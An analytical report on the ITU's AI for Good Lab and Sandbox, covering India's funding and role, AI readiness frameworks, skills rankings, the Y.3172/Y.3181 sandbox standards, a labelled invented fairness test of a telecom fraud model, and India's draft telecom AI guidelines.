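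India has given the ITU money for related work. According to the ITU, India's communications ministry, which includes DoT, paid 27,500 francs in 2025 for AI for Good at the India Mobile Congress. This was presumably for the event held there that October. *India likely to host ITU Plenipotentiary Conference 2030* reports that on 8 May 2026 the communications minister told the ITU Council that India would make a voluntary contribution to help carry out resolutions of the ITU's standards assemblies, on subjects including AI, 6G and digital public infrastructure. This was two months before the Lab's launch, and the report does not connect the contribution to the Lab. Part of the money could still support India's Lab, since the same ITU bureau handles both standards and the Lab.

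The payment for the 2025 event was about 0.1 per cent of the 24.5 million francs in extra contributions that the ITU received that year. It would cover a workshop, but not much of a ten-month programme with several technical projects. The ITU published its list for 2025 in April 2026, so the list for 2026 should appear next spring and may show whether India has paid for a Lab.

India also had a diplomatic reason to publicize its work with the ITU in October. It was seeking re-election to the Council and the post of director of the agency's radio bureau, and had held 15 meetings with other members during the spring Council session to win their support. The agency's main conference opened about a month after the workshop. Countries routinely campaign this way, and India could want both votes and a working Sandbox, but the timing helps explain why a planning meeting was publicized like a launch.

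### The other nine pilot countries

Five of the ten pilot countries are in Africa: Cameroon, Mozambique, Tanzania, Zambia and Zimbabwe. The other five are India, Nepal, Peru, the United Arab Emirates and Uzbekistan. The ITU named all ten in July but did not describe what any of them had done in the Sandbox. The term "activities" could mean a working installation, a research project or a single training session.

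There are a few traces of related work, though none of it was necessarily connected with the Sandbox. The ITU's events calendar listed a youth robotics contest in Tanzania for 29 April 2026. In Peru, the UN Office on Drugs and Crime provided 1,000 francs in 2025, about the size of a competition prize, for a project that uses AI to find clandestine runways. Officials from Nepal took part in the standards workshop in India in May 2025.

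The Emirates appear in the ITU's accounts mainly as a donor. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, which developed the Falcon models, gave 187,500 francs to the 2025 summit, and the country's telecom regulator gave 150,000 to another ITU event. Zimbabwe's regulator contributed 5,000 francs towards a dinner. The ITU lists no payments from Cameroon, Mozambique, Nepal, Peru, Tanzania, Uzbekistan or Zambia, so these seven governments apparently took part in the Sandbox without making a separate cash contribution that year, though the Lab's rules would now require one.

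The country projects that the ITU describes most fully are outside the pilot countries. Its March report to the Council covers generative AI for public services in the Gambia, Lesotho and Bangladesh, and planned AI clubs for schools in Ghana, Nigeria, South Africa, Kenya and Côte d'Ivoire. The report's paragraph on the Sandbox doesn't name any country that uses it.

The nine may have been active despite the thin record. A regulator in Harare or a university in Tashkent may have published details that never reached the ITU's main pages, and early technical work often goes unreported. But the list of ten countries is not evidence that the model has been tested and is ready to spread. To judge that, an outsider would need to know at least who used the Sandbox in each country, what they built there and whether anyone still uses the result.

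### The ITU's mandate and money for AI

The ITU's member states set the limits of its work. Its AI activities rest mainly on three resolutions, which members adopted in Bucharest in 2022, New Delhi in 2024 and Baku in 2025. The Bucharest text, Resolution 214, has the most authority because it came from the Plenipotentiary Conference, the ITU's highest decision-making body, which meets every four years. Its title pairs AI with telecommunications and information technology. That subject clearly covers using AI to manage a phone network. It less clearly covers helping a ministry test software that diagnoses disease, although the ITU can reasonably argue that such software is information technology too.

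Some members want the ITU to stay closer to its technical work. The RCC, a group of communications authorities from former Soviet states, reported that governments failed to agree at a meeting on a draft of the ITU's strategy for 2028 to 2031. They disagreed partly over whether to limit the strategy to the ITU's technical mandate and avoid spreading resources more widely. A strict limit could leave the Lab's standards work untouched but threaten its work on health, farming and schools.

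The next Plenipotentiary Conference ended in Doha on 27 November 2026. *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) reports that members agreed to promote the secure and interoperable use of AI, support international AI standards, and help developing countries build the skills and capacity to benefit from AI. These priorities give the Lab's training and standards work clear political backing. The published summary does not mention the Lab or shared computing power, so public AI infrastructure has less direct backing.

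It is too early to say whether the conference changed the mandate itself. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* noted that only authorised users can open the provisional Final Acts, the formal record of what members decided. Of the 179 countries that attended, 158 signed the Final Acts, which may or may not contain a revised Resolution 214.

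There is little sign of a large increase in funding. In March the secretariat asked for extra money to sustain and expand its AI work. The request is in a budget document that proposes distributing part of the agency's 2025 savings, according to another ITU paper. The Council passed a resolution on dividing those savings, which the ITU listed in May, but it is unclear how much went to AI. One year's savings can pay for short-term work, but they are a poor basis for a facility that needs staff every year.

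The longer-term outlook was also tight before Doha. In its draft financial plan for 2028 to 2031, the ITU limited planned spending to expected revenue. It did forecast growth in the fees that satellite operators pay to register their networks, from 16.2 million francs in 2024–2025 to 25 million in 2030–2031, but those fees pay for processing the filings, and the ITU expects more of that work. Unless members agreed on a more generous plan in November, the Lab will have to rely on host governments and outside donors for much of its cash.

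## How the Lab assesses AI readiness and builds skills

The ITU wants a country to assess its AI readiness before deciding what to take from the Lab. AI readiness is the ability to benefit from AI, which depends on factors such as data, skills, infrastructure and standards. ITU's *AI Ready* (2026), an interim report from January, contains the latest version of the agency's method. The method works fairly well as a checklist for a team planning an AI project, but it is not yet a way to score countries, and the report contains no score for India or any other country.

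### How the ITU built its framework

To assess AI readiness, ITU staff collected examples of people using AI on practical problems, identified their common features, and turned these into things a country could measure. The first version of the assessment, ITU's *AI Ready* (2024), draws on 30 use cases in fields such as farming, health, road safety and disaster response. It derives six factors from them: open data, research, the capacity to deploy AI, standards, open-source software, and sandboxes for testing.

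To test the factors in practice, the ITU and Saudi Arabia launched a pilot "Plugfest" at a summit in Riyadh in 2024. In the telecom industry, a plugfest is a meeting where engineers from different companies check that their equipment works together. In the ITU's version, project teams "plug in" their own region's data, models, tools and training programmes and report on their work. Selected teams also received cloud credits, which the Lab now promises too.

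The ITU recruited 88 experts from 38 countries to advise the teams and comment on the framework. About a third work in universities and another third in ministries or regulators, and 62.5% come from developing countries. The January report's contributors include officials from India, Zimbabwe and Cameroon, three of the Lab's pilot countries. India's contributor works at DoT.

In July, the ITU credited the pilot countries with Sandbox activity but did not describe it. Some of that activity may have come from the Plugfest, whose projects included work on Kiswahili in Tanzania and on Shona and Ndebele in Zimbabwe. Some of the 2024 use cases also came from countries that later became pilots, including an irrigation system on test plots around Dodoma in Tanzania, a sign-language translator for health services in Zimbabwe, and a chatbot that answers questions about government rules in the United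 Arab Emirates. It is not certain that the ITU was referring to any of these projects.

The bottom-up method keeps the framework close to real work, but it has a serious limitation. The ITU looked for factors that help AI projects succeed by studying mostly projects that their own developers had submitted. It would also need to study a good number of failed projects to learn what separates success from failure. If the failed projects also had open data and a sandbox, those factors would explain much less than the framework implies.

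### What changed between 2024 and 2026

Both versions use the same six factors, but in 2026 the ITU added 13 dimensions under them, such as how much AI is part of people's everyday work, how well AI includes people with disabilities, and whether ministries coordinate with one another. Each dimension has its own indicators, which the ITU calls metrics. The differences between the two versions' measures show how the ITU's thinking changed.

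| Factor | A measure from 2024 | A measure from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open data | Number of open data repositories | Share of datasets under agreements with partners |
| Research | Number of papers published and cited | Number and quality of locally developed solutions |
| Deployment | Number of connectivity options | Percentage of time that cameras and control rooms are working |
| Standards | Registrations for ITU webinars | Time and energy saved by using AI |
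| Open source | Lines of code in published software | Results from adapted open models compared with closed ones |
| Sandbox | Number of trusted sandboxes | Number of experts trained each year to work with AI |

Most of the older measures are counts of things that are easy to count. Treating webinar registrations as evidence of support for standards also rewards a country for paying attention to the ITU. Several of the newer measures are better because they assess whether AI does any good. Others are still far from usable. For cultural sensitivity, the ITU gives the example of whether a system can recognise an appropriate joke in the local language, but does not explain how to score this.

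The January report also has a shorter checklist for policymakers, covering data, digital infrastructure, digital skills, the innovation ecosystem and AI policy. It relies more on ordinary statistics, such as the number of data centres and of science and engineering graduates. Skills and policy have their own headings, although neither is one of the six factors in the detailed framework. There, the ITU puts human skills under the sandbox factor because people could use training materials in a sandbox. This is an odd placement, since skills are one of the programme's three pillars.

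Some of the statistics need correcting before a government relies on them. The ITU puts global internet use at 55.56%, far below its own usual estimate, perhaps because the figure is an average across countries rather than people. It also says that 57% of countries have more than 60% of their people online and that nearly half have less than 50%, which cannot both be true. Its table on income and digital skills covers 24 countries, of which 17 are rich and only one, Malawi, is poor, and it leaves out India. The ITU concludes that digital skills grow fastest in middle-income countries, but the table has only one figure per country, so it cannot show growth.

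The ITU had meant to release this version in July 2025, and it still calls the result interim.

### A wildfire system and the six factors

Embrace the Forest, one of the 2024 use cases, is a system for preventing and detecting wildfires, with pilots in Brazil, Portugal and two reserves in India. Cameras monitor densely populated areas for smoke and changes in light, and satellites cover remote areas. Local people help decide where the cameras go because they know where fires tend to break out.

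The system uses both open and closed data. Satellite heat readings can be public, but the camera footage is private, so another team could reuse only some of the data. The system also needs research into both how fire moves through a particular forest and how to train image-recognition models, and the same people rarely have expertise in both. Deploying it requires camera sites, electricity and a network connection, often in places that have none of them.

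Standards matter when an alert has to reach several organisations, because a fire brigade, a park authority and a power company may all use different software. According to the ITU, power companies in Brazil have a strong reason to cooperate because they have to cut the current when fire threatens a line, and every cut counts against their performance targets. The system's software is less open, since the developers use proprietary algorithms to predict and detect fires. A sandbox helps because large fires are rare, and a team can simulate many more of them than its cameras will record.

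The 2026 framework adds measures that would show whether these efforts work, including the area burnt, the share of alerts that a brigade acts on, and the time between the first detection and the brigade setting out. The last is probably the most valuable, because a region could have good data, models and cameras and still lose the forest if the nearest brigade is a day's drive away. The ITU found a similar problem among its Plugfest projects. In some countries the AI performed well, but people lacked the infrastructure to act on its predictions.

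The ITU's one figure for how long fires last comes from the Pantanal, a vast wetland mostly in Brazil, where firefighters spent an average of 31 days in direct combat per operation in 2024. The ITU gives no separate figures for operations with and without AI, so this average is only a baseline. If it fell in a later year, evaluators would also have to rule out the weather as the cause, because a wet season shortens fires.

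### Software for self-assessment

The ITU plans to turn the framework into a software toolkit. A ministry, company or charity would upload documents such as project reports. A language model would search these and the ITU's own collection, then produce an assessment, a list of gaps and recommendations. The ITU scheduled a demonstration for July 2026, the month it announced the Lab. No country's results seem to be public yet.

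Ministries often write reports partly to look good, and software that analyzes those reports will tend to repeat their optimistic claims. The ITU requires the toolkit to check where datasets come from and to use expert guidance to validate data. These checks should catch some errors, but they won't reveal that a pilot that looks successful in reports stopped running when its grant ended. An interview with the clinic that was supposed to use the pilot might reveal this.

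Users can also decide how much each measure counts. If a country scores 0.8 for open-source software and 0.3 for data quality, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give it an overall score of 0.70, while reversing the weights gives it 0.40. To address this, the ITU requires anyone who wants to rank self-assessments to publish the weights, along with results from a standard model that is the same for everyone. For private use, choosing the weights is an advantage because a government that mainly wants to help maize farmers can keep a lack of robots from lowering its score.

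Officials should also check what happens to their data. The ITU requires that uploaded documents stay in the country and that the toolkit delete them after use, but the toolkit keeps the records it derives from them in a knowledge base in the ITU's Sandbox. This hardly matters for a published crop report, but a health ministry would want to know how much of an original document someone could reconstruct from those records.

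### Readiness once AI is already in use

The UN Development Programme (UNDP) has done more than the ITU to assess actual countries. UNDP says its assessments combine desk research, interviews and workshops to validate the findings. Its tool covers government as a user of AI, government as an enabler of AI, and ethics. It places each area in one of five phases, from "basic" to "transformational", as the UN Innovation Network's *Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment (AIRA) 2024* (2024) explains for Bhutan.

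One such assessment scored Montenegro 3.2 out of 5 for enabling AI and 2.4 for using it in government, according to Digital Watch's *The Artificial Intelligence Landscape Assessment (AILA)* (2024). The country had no national AI strategy and no dedicated system for buying AI, but individuals in government were already using tools like ChatGPT.

*Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (UNDP, July 2026) draws general lessons from 26 of UNDP's country assessments. It argues that readiness means something different once AI is in use. AI enters a government through purchasing contracts, suppliers' platforms and infrastructure decisions, often before anyone has declared the country ready. At that point, an assessment works best as a diagnosis of which conditions are holding the country back, where the government is becoming dependent on a supplier, and which abilities it needs to steer AI towards public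 benefit.

The ITU's factors help a team that wants to build something identify what is missing, while UNDP's questions are more useful to a government that already uses AI in its offices but may not know how much. The second situation is more common in India, which has more than 170 million AI users. The Indian government would probably benefit more from a list of departments that rely on software they cannot inspect than from another estimate of whether the country is ready.

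UNDP did not rank countries or combine their scores in this study, so the study gives no rank for India. UNDP also does not present the 26 governments as a representative sample. They asked for the assessments, so they may be more interested in AI than most governments, or more worried about it.

Stanford University's Global Vibrancy Index does rank countries, and India came third in 2026, behind the United States and China, according to the Indian newspaper Free Press Journal. India was second for economic competitiveness, the number of AI projects on GitHub (a website where programmers share code), and how favourably people talk about AI on social media. Favourable talk on social media is little evidence that a district hospital could run diagnostic software.

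Rankings can mislead even when the data is sound. UNCTAD (2025), the UN's trade and development body, publishes an index of countries' readiness for new technologies and warns that differences in rank may not reflect differences in capacity. Ten countries with almost the same score still get ten different ranks. UNCTAD considers the scores a better guide. Public rankings also give governments an incentive to do whatever raises their position quickly, such as publishing an AI strategy, even if they would learn more from fixing their health records.

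### Whether readiness scores predict results

Nobody seems to have shown that countries with high readiness scores later get better results from AI. The ITU cannot do so yet, because it planned its first round of self-assessments for 2026. UNDP's study looks for patterns in how governments adopt AI and does not test whether readiness scores predict results.

A proper test would score countries' AI readiness now and check several years later which ones had working AI systems that people still used. The scores would also have to predict this better than national income does. Rich countries have more data centres, more graduates and more money to rescue a failing project, so a score based on almost any list of such things will appear to predict success.

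In a rough comparison with Microsoft's figures on AI use, only the United States among the top three countries in Stanford's index is above the world average. India and China are both slightly below it. The index is not meant to predict everyday use, so we can infer very little from India's third place about whether ordinary Indians are benefiting.

The ITU's readiness work describes a planned chatbot for farmers that would combine Indian agencies' data on soil, weather and agriculture. In support, it cites a World Economic Forum pilot with 7,000 farmers in the Khammam district of Telangana, whose net income reportedly doubled in six months. This is the closest the work comes to an Indian result, but the pilot appears to have been a separate project, so it is not evidence for the chatbot. The ITU also mentions no comparison group, and better prices or rainfall could account for some of the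 gain. The finding is promising enough to justify a controlled trial, which a Lab could usefully fund.

### The skills programmes

The Lab's skills programmes are easier to judge than its readiness framework because most of them are already running. The machine-learning challenges can produce useful tools as well as skills. One project, linked to an ITU contest in 2024, is a cheap weather station for farmers in Ghana, where national forecasts are too general for a single farm. The station has no moving parts. Its microphones record rain and wind, and a model small enough to run on the device uses the sound to estimate rainfall intensity and wind direction. Soil sensors measure moisture, acidity and nutrients.

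In October 2025 the ITU launched a challenge in Johannesburg in which contestants build the basic structure of the readiness toolkit's knowledge base. Contestants get practice on a real product and the ITU saves some development work, but the quality of the toolkit, which is meant for governments, then depends partly on who enters the challenge.

The ITU's July press release gives two totals for the Innovation Factory. The first is the more than 200 start-ups that took part in the contest. The second, more than 1,000 start-ups, must refer to a larger group, perhaps everyone who has applied or joined the ITU's wider network over the years, but that is a guess. The lower number is safer to quote for the contest. Neither total shows how many of the companies survived or found customers in developing countries.

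India's part is clearest in youth robotics. The 2025 India Mobile Congress hosted the Indian round of a robotics competition about ending hunger, which the ITU organises with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. The team Heyansh won the junior category and a place in the final in Geneva in July 2026, AI for Good reported. India's part in the other programmes is harder to establish because the ITU's headline totals do not include national figures. India has so many programmers that it very likely supplies a good share of the people who take the AI Skills Coalition's courses and enter open contests.

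One way to judge all this training is by a measure in the ITU's readiness framework, the overlap between people who know a field, such as nursing or farming, and people who know AI. Robotics contests and start-up competitions mainly add people who know AI. A country that wants to check AI systems before it buys them also needs nurses who can spot a bad recommendation and agricultural advisers who can tell when a model wasn't trained on data from soil like theirs. The Lab's classes for policymakers provide a little of this kind of training, and a country could ask for similar classes for other professions.

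### India's rank in AI skills

Scindia told the October workshop that India ranks first in the world in "relative AI skill penetration". The claim is accurate and comes from the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey by Stanford HAI, the institute behind the Vibrancy Index. In the report's LinkedIn data, India scored 2.95, the United States 2.02 and Germany 1.83, against a global average of 1.

LinkedIn has explained the calculation in earlier editions of the index. It finds the 50 skills that best characterise each occupation in a country, based on what members write in their profiles, and works out what share of them are AI skills. It then compares the country with the world across the same occupations:

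*relative penetration = average AI share in the country ÷ average AI share worldwide*

In an imaginary country with two occupations, AI skills make up 9 of the top 50 skills for data analysts (18%) and 3 of the top 50 for marketing managers (6%), an average of 12%. Worldwide, the figures for the same occupations are 3 of 50 (6%) and 1 of 50 (2%), an average of 4%. The country's relative penetration is 12 ÷ 4, or 3, about the same as India's.

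The imaginary country would score 3 whether it had a thousand data analysts or a million, because the calculation does not depend on the number of people. India's score means that AI skills are unusually prominent in the profiles of Indians who use LinkedIn, compared with the profiles of people elsewhere in the same jobs. It does not mean that India has three times as many AI specialists as other countries, or that Indians in general are three times as likely to have AI skills.

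Most Indians have no LinkedIn profile, and those who do are more likely to work in offices and to write English. Members also list their own skills, which nobody tests. In a crowded market for software jobs, people have a strong incentive to add "machine learning" to a profile after a short course. China, the most obvious rival, is missing from Stanford's chart, and LinkedIn closed its service there in 2023, so "first globally" means first among the countries that LinkedIn can measure.

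The average also combines very different scores for Indian men (3.05) and Indian women (1.94). Even so, Indian women score higher than the men of every other country on the chart except the United States. IANS's *Women in India top AI-related skills globally, higher than US* reports that the women's score rose from 1.61 a year earlier.

AI skills and AI use do not always go together. The United Arab Emirates scores 1.37 on LinkedIn's measure of AI skills, less than half of India's figure, but leads the world in AI use. India has a highly skilled group of professionals, but its AI use is about average. It is therefore well placed to train people in other countries, if it can spare the trainers. These skills do much less for Indian farmers, who benefit only if some of the professionals build tools for farming instead of for foreign clients.

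Zeki, a company that tracks AI talent outside China, found 50,460 AI authors and inventors in India in 2025, according to ThePrint (2026). India ranked second, behind the United States (220,520) and just ahead of Germany (48,520). But India has about 17 times as many people as Germany, so it has roughly 35 AI authors and inventors per million people, compared with nearly 580 in Germany.

### India's share of AI projects on GitHub

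The minister's other claim was that Indian developers contribute about 5.2% of the open-source AI projects on GitHub that have ten or more stars, which are bookmarks added by users. This claim also holds up, as IANS traced the same figure to Stanford's 2026 index. Stanford HAI counted 5.6 million AI projects on the site, and the ten-star threshold excludes those that hardly anyone has noticed, such as homework and abandoned experiments.

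The United States had 31.7% of these projects in 2025, down from nearly 80% in 2011 but still about six times India's share. India's share is still growing, while China's has been flat since 2019. However, India's share of projects remains well below its share of the world's population, which is more than a sixth.

The ten-star threshold is low, and a project that ten people bookmarked counts the same as one that thousands of companies depend on. Many projects also have contributors in several countries, so assigning each project to one country is only approximate. The ITU puts more weight on contributions to the core of leading open-source AI, such as model designs and training software, than on applications built on top, but the 5.2% figure does not separate the two. A more useful figure for the Lab would be the number of Indian developers who maintain tools that a ministry in Zambia or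 Nepal could install and get help with.

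## Testing AI in a sandbox for fairness, robustness and safety

The AI for Good Sandbox, the infrastructure part of the Lab, is a technical sandbox. This is an isolated computing environment where people can run an AI system, often on copied or simulated data, without affecting anyone outside it. In a regulatory sandbox, by contrast, an authority supervises a company's trial of a new product, often on real customers, and usually relaxes some of its rules for a limited time. A hospital, bank or phone company that uses the AI for Good Sandbox still has to obey the same laws as before.

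### Technical and regulatory sandboxes

Programmers have long tested code in sandboxes, closed environments where a mistake cannot damage the wider system. In 2015 Britain's financial regulator borrowed the idea and the name so that firms could try out new financial services. *Sandboxes for AI* (Datasphere Initiative, 2025) counts 66 sandboxes for data, AI or technology worldwide in January 2025, some still in preparation. Of these, 31 were national sandboxes specifically for AI. The report distinguishes regulatory sandboxes from operational ones, which give people pooled data to experiment with, and from hybrids of the two. The AI for Good Sandbox is closest to the operational type, though it also offers computing power and software tools.

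Regulatory sandboxes vary in how far they relax the rules. Datasphere Initiative (2024) wrote that firms can often test products in them "without the full weight of regulatory or operational constraints". The European Union puts more stress on compliance. Its AI Act requires member states to set up AI sandboxes in which regulators and developers look for risks together and ensure that systems comply with the Act.

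At least two of the Lab's pilot countries already have sandboxes for financial technology or start-ups. Connecting Africa's *The role of African regulatory sandboxes in the age of AI* lists Zambia's fintech sandbox and Mozambique's incubator sandbox among the continent's successes. A Zambian start-up with a model that scores loan applicants could use the AI for Good Sandbox to find out whether the model works, then the fintech sandbox to try it on real borrowers under supervision.

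India also has sandbox guidelines for telecoms, dating from 2024. Digital Watch's *Trusted Connections* describes them as part of an approach that leaves low-risk uses of AI to self-regulation and puts stricter duties on high-risk ones. An Indian company that says its product "went through the sandbox" could therefore mean either that engineers tested the product or that an authority, which alone can give permission to operate, let the company try it on the public.

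The ITU makes the distinction slightly less clear by offering governments toolkits for "what if" questions about AI policy. Officials could use simulated data to estimate the effects of a proposed rule, but doing so would not change anyone's legal duties.

### The machine-learning pipeline

In its readiness work, the ITU traces the sandbox idea to two of its telecom standards, Y.3172 and Y.3181. The older one, *Architectural framework for machine learning in future networks including IMT-2020* (Y.3172, 2019), describes how to build machine learning into a phone network. IMT-2020 is the ITU's name for 5G. The standard's main idea is the pipeline, a chain of steps, or nodes, that turns data into an action. The Lab's hands-on Sandbox training also uses this pipeline, so staff from a health or farm ministry would learn it too.

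To illustrate what each node does, suppose a phone company wants a model that flags fraudulent mobile connections, such as those criminals open with false papers and use for scam calls.

| Node | Its job | In the fraud model |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Produces data | Call records and registration forms |
| Collector | Gathers data from one or more sources | Brings the records together from across the network |
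| Preprocessor | Cleans and combines data | Removes duplicates and counts each connection's calls per hour |
| Model | Makes a prediction | Gives each connection a fraud score from 0 to 1 |
| Policy | Applies the operator's rules to the prediction | Flags every score above 0.8 for a human reviewer |
| Distributor | Sends the result where it has to go | Passes each case to the right regional office |
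| Sink | Acts on the result | Suspends the connection or leaves it open |

The nodes are logical, so one computer can do the work of several nodes. Another component, the orchestrator, manages the chain and can replace one model with another. It works from what the ITU calls an "ML intent", a description of the use case and its requirements.

Dividing the system this way helps a team find faults outside the model. For example, if the preprocessor discards records with missing fields, and old handsets produce more of those records, the model has less data on people with old phones. Retraining it on the same data won't help. The policy node matters just as much to the subscriber, because the company's rule determines whether a score of 0.85 leads to a request for identity papers or a disconnected phone.

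The pipeline fits phone networks better than some of the Lab's other subjects. Network equipment produces a steady stream of data and carries out the commands it receives. A chatbot for farmers gives its output to a person, who may misread the advice, distrust it or have no money to follow it. A team can still draw such a project as seven nodes, but the last node, the farmer, will be much harder to simulate than network equipment.

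### How the sandbox copies a network

The second standard, Y.3181, describes the sandbox itself. Delegates finished the ITU draft, *Architectural framework for Machine Learning Sandbox in future networks including IMT-2020* (2022), in Geneva in July 2022, and the ITU published the standard that September. India did a large share of the work. Its communications ministry submitted the draft text, India and a Catalan research centre proposed the last round of changes, and three of the draft's five listed contacts worked at TEC. TEC's staff therefore know this design about as well as anyone, which qualifies them to help other pilot countries more than most of what the minister cited in October.

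The draft gives several reasons for keeping a new model off a live network. A model may do well on its test data and badly on new cases, a problem called overfitting. Systems that learn by trial and error try poor settings before they find good ones, which makes the network worse in the meantime. Learning systems that share a network can also interfere with each other. For example, one might switch off a mast at night to save power while another is moving calls to it.

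A test begins when the orchestrator sends the use case and the operator's policies to a simulation manager. The manager's designer determines what the test needs to simulate, and its composer chooses and installs the simulators, which may be existing tools such as the network simulator ns-3. The composer also connects the simulators to an evaluation pipeline, which resembles the real pipeline but runs on the simulated network. Simulated sources then produce data, the model makes predictions, and simulated sinks act on them.

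During the run, software plug-ins measure the model's performance, and a monitoring agent checks both the model and the simulation. A post-processor turns the raw logs into a standard format for the orchestrator, which can then have the model retrained or compare it with other models. The sandbox can also exchange models and their test results with a marketplace, a catalogue where operators find models. This would suit the Lab's aim of reuse, because a regulator in Nepal could check how an Indian model performed before trying it.

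The draft contains 26 requirements. Twenty are mandatory for anyone who claims to follow the standard, including the ability to test several pipelines at once and measure their joint effect on the network. The other six are recommendations, so, surprisingly, a sandbox can conform without considering the quality of its simulated data or isolating tests for different networks from each other. Poor simulated data could make every other result worthless, so a country that sets up a sandbox would be wise to treat the recommendation on data quality as mandatory.

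None of the 26 requirements mentions fairness. The ITU suggested measuring a model by its accuracy, precision (the share of flags that are right), recall (the share of real cases caught), speed and memory use, but left the choice of measures to the description of the use case. In effect, the team that wants to launch a product can choose how it is tested, and the fraud team could pass without comparing one region with another. The participants in New Delhi wanted the Sandbox to check fairness, robustness and safety. Y.3181 gives them a place to run such tests and some techniques for robustness, but they would have to find the fairness tests and the pass marks elsewhere.

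### The AI Bharat 5G/6G Sandbox

India had already tried a sandbox of this type in 2024. Neeraj Mittal, then the telecom secretary, launched the AI Bharat 5G/6G Sandbox, and the ITU and DoT used it for a hackathon before the standards assembly that October. Bustos Iliescu's *Shaping the Future of Telecommunications* describes an online round from 7 August to 30 September with 172 participants in 88 teams, of which 31 submitted a project. Twelve teams reached a 40-hour final in New Delhi on 7 and 8 October. Their members and mentors came from India, Tanzania, Zimbabwe, Nigeria and the United Kingdom.

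The teams could either build a machine-learning pipeline for a use of 5G or 6G, following Y.3172, or write an xApp, a small program that helps a radio network to run itself. Both tasks were based on ITU standards. Their projects included work on city traffic, public transport, flood monitoring and waste collection. One team worked on scheduling network resources with drones, another on predicting when a network would fail, and a third, AuratRaksha, on women's security.

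The budget was small. Prizes totaled $4,500, and teams had $1,000 in cloud credits to train their models, though it is unclear whether each team received that amount. Credits worth $1,000 would buy a few hundred hours on a high-end chip, enough for a modest model of network traffic.

This was probably at least part of the Sandbox activity that the ITU credited to India in July 2026. It shows that the two organisers can run a contest around the pipeline and attract people from other countries, including Tanzania and Zimbabwe, which are now pilots too. It is much weaker evidence that they can test products. The judges considered how well each model worked, whether it suited future networks and how it served the UN's development goals. Bustos Iliescu reports no test for fairness or safety and does not follow any project beyond the final, so it is unclear whether a flood monitor built in 40 hours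 would work in a monsoon.

### TEC's fairness standard and the fraud model

TEC could supply the fairness tests missing from Y.3181. Its voluntary standard for assessing and rating the fairness of AI systems, TEC 57050:2023, has three steps. The team first assesses the risk of bias by working out whom the system could treat worse and why. It then chooses fairness measures and sets a threshold for each. Finally, it tests the system in different scenarios and compares the results with the thresholds.

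For the fraud model, the team might suspect that one region is at risk because many people there are seasonal workers, who change SIM cards often and make bursts of calls, as some fraudsters do. The team therefore tests the model on 11,000 subscribers in each of two regions. The following results are invented.

| | Region A | Region B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest subscribers | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
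| Fraudulent subscribers | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Fraudulent subscribers caught | 900 | 900 | 1,800 |
| Honest subscribers wrongly flagged | 200 | 500 | 700 |
| Accuracy | 97.3% | 94.5% | 95.9% |
| Error rate for honest subscribers | 2% | 5% | 3.5% |
| Share of flagged subscribers who are honest | 18% | 36% | 28% |

Accuracy is the share of all subscribers whom the model classifies correctly. It catches 1,800 fraudsters and clears 19,300 honest people, so its pooled accuracy is:

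*(1,800 + 19,300) ÷ 22,000 = 95.9%*

The pooled figure does not show that an honest person in region B is two and a half times as likely to be flagged as one in region A, or that more than a third of the people flagged in region B have done nothing wrong, so it would look good in a presentation despite these problems.

Whether the model passes depends on the second step of the procedure. If the team measures fairness by the share of fraudsters caught, the regions are equal at 90%. If it compares the share of honest people whom the model clears, region B's 95% is about 97% of region A's 98%, which most people would call close. If it compares the share of honest people whom the model flags, region B's 5% is 250% of region A's 2%. All three comparisons are correct and use the same test, but the last is the most relevant because the people harmed are honest people who lose their phones. A team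 that picks its measure after seeing the results can nearly always find one that it passes, so it should commit to the measure and the threshold in advance or let somebody else choose them.

A fairness test also doesn't settle what to do next. If the team required a higher score before flagging anyone in region B, wrong flags there might fall from 500 to 200, and the number of fraudsters caught from 900 to 800. That would mean 300 fewer honest people facing suspicion, but 100 more fraudulent lines staying open. Reasonable people could disagree about that trade-off, especially if each of those lines were used to rob several pensioners. Better data that helped the model recognise seasonal work might let it clear more honest people without missing more criminals.

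### Robustness, safety and incident reports

Robustness is a system's ability to keep working when its inputs change, whether by accident or through an attack. For the fraud model, the team could delete a tenth of the call records, add a new tariff that makes people call more, or simulate criminals who spread their calls over twice as many SIM cards. If the model then catches 500 fraudsters in a region instead of 900, it has mostly learned the criminals' old calling patterns. The team should also repeat the comparison between regions under each change, because a model may be robust in one region but fail in the other.

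Safety concerns the damage a mistake does, which depends heavily on the nodes after the model. A safety test of the fraud system would check whether a reviewer can overrule a flag, how quickly an honest customer gets their line back, and whether a suspended phone can still call an ambulance. It would also check what happens when the software stops. In September, Anil Kumar Lahoti, the head of the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI), told an industry event that operators should prepare for such situations. According to The Pioneer's *TRAI chief urges safeguards and oversight for telecom AI* (2026), he also warned about wrongly identifying legitimate customers as harmful, and wanted suitable thresholds and ways to review such decisions.

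Incident reports cover failures that testing misses. TEC has a national standard for them, as it does for robustness. Without a common format, operators may describe the same failure too differently for anyone to compare their reports. For a wrongly suspended connection, a useful record would include the system and its version, the cause, the number of people affected, how long they were cut off and how the company responded. With enough such records, an investigator could notice, for example, that three companies had wrongly suspended seasonal workers' connections.

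In February 2026, a panel that included TEC and the operator Vodafone was still calling for an AI incident database for critical telecom systems, according to the news site Goemkarponn. TEC can design the reporting form, but operators have little reason to report embarrassing incidents voluntarily, so a database will probably need a rule requiring them to report.

The National Working Group on AI Standardisation, which is meant to keep Indian standards in line with the ITU's, could help with the gap in Y.3181. India brought the sandbox design to the ITU in 2022 and could now propose a fairness procedure to go with it. If members agreed, all ten pilot countries would have a common test to start from. Each would still need its own thresholds and comparison groups, since comparing regions or castes may make sense in India but not in Peru.

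### The telecom regulator's draft guidelines

The rule may come from TRAI. On 30 October 2026, three weeks after the workshop, it published draft guidelines on the responsible use of AI in telecom networks and services. They apply the government's general AI governance guidelines to the sector, according to IANS's *TRAI releases draft guidelines on responsible use of AI in telecommunication networks* (2026). Comments closed on 27 November. The draft has no date for a final decision and is not yet binding.

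EconoTimes' *India’s TRAI Proposes AI Rules for Applicable Authorized Telecom Entities* (2026) gives the fullest account. Each operator would adopt a board-approved AI policy and classify its systems as high, medium or low risk. It would carry out validation, conformity and impact assessments before deploying or changing a system, and a designated officer would have to approve each system before use. A committee under a senior executive would oversee the work. The operator would remain accountable for the results even if it had bought the system from someone else.

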